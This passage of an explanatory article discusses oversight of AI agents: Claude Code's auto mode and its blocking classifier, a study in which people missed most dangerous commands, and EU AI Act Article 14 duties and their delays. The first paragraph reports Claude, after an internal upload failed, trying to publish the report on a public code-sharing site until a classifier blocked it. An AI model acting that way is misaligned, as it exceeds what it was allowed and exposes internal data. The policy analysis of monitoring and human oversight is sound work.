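Claude can also make more assumptions in auto mode, because it can look for another approach without consulting the user, and the new approach may be worse than the old one. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

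Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it said most of its Claude apps would follow the next week. It still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands raises doubts about how well this works, although people might pay more attention if they were rarely asked to review commands.

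Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, much as the Princeton argument would suggest.

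Lawmakers have delayed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Even then, the duties will not apply to many agents. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that decides who gets a university place could qualify, but one that shops for eggs or edits a start-up's database probably would not.

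Article 14 doesn't require an agent to ask about an ambiguous instruction, and for most high-risk systems it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because it creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from that policy, but its tester study supports the argument. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the Act's oversight rules suit systems that people use directly better than agents meant to work largely alone. Fowler, for example, had left the room, so a stop button would not have helped him.

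The duty to help overseers stay alert to automation bias could be more useful if regulators asked for evidence that this help works. Providers could test overseers with planted wrong actions and report the results.
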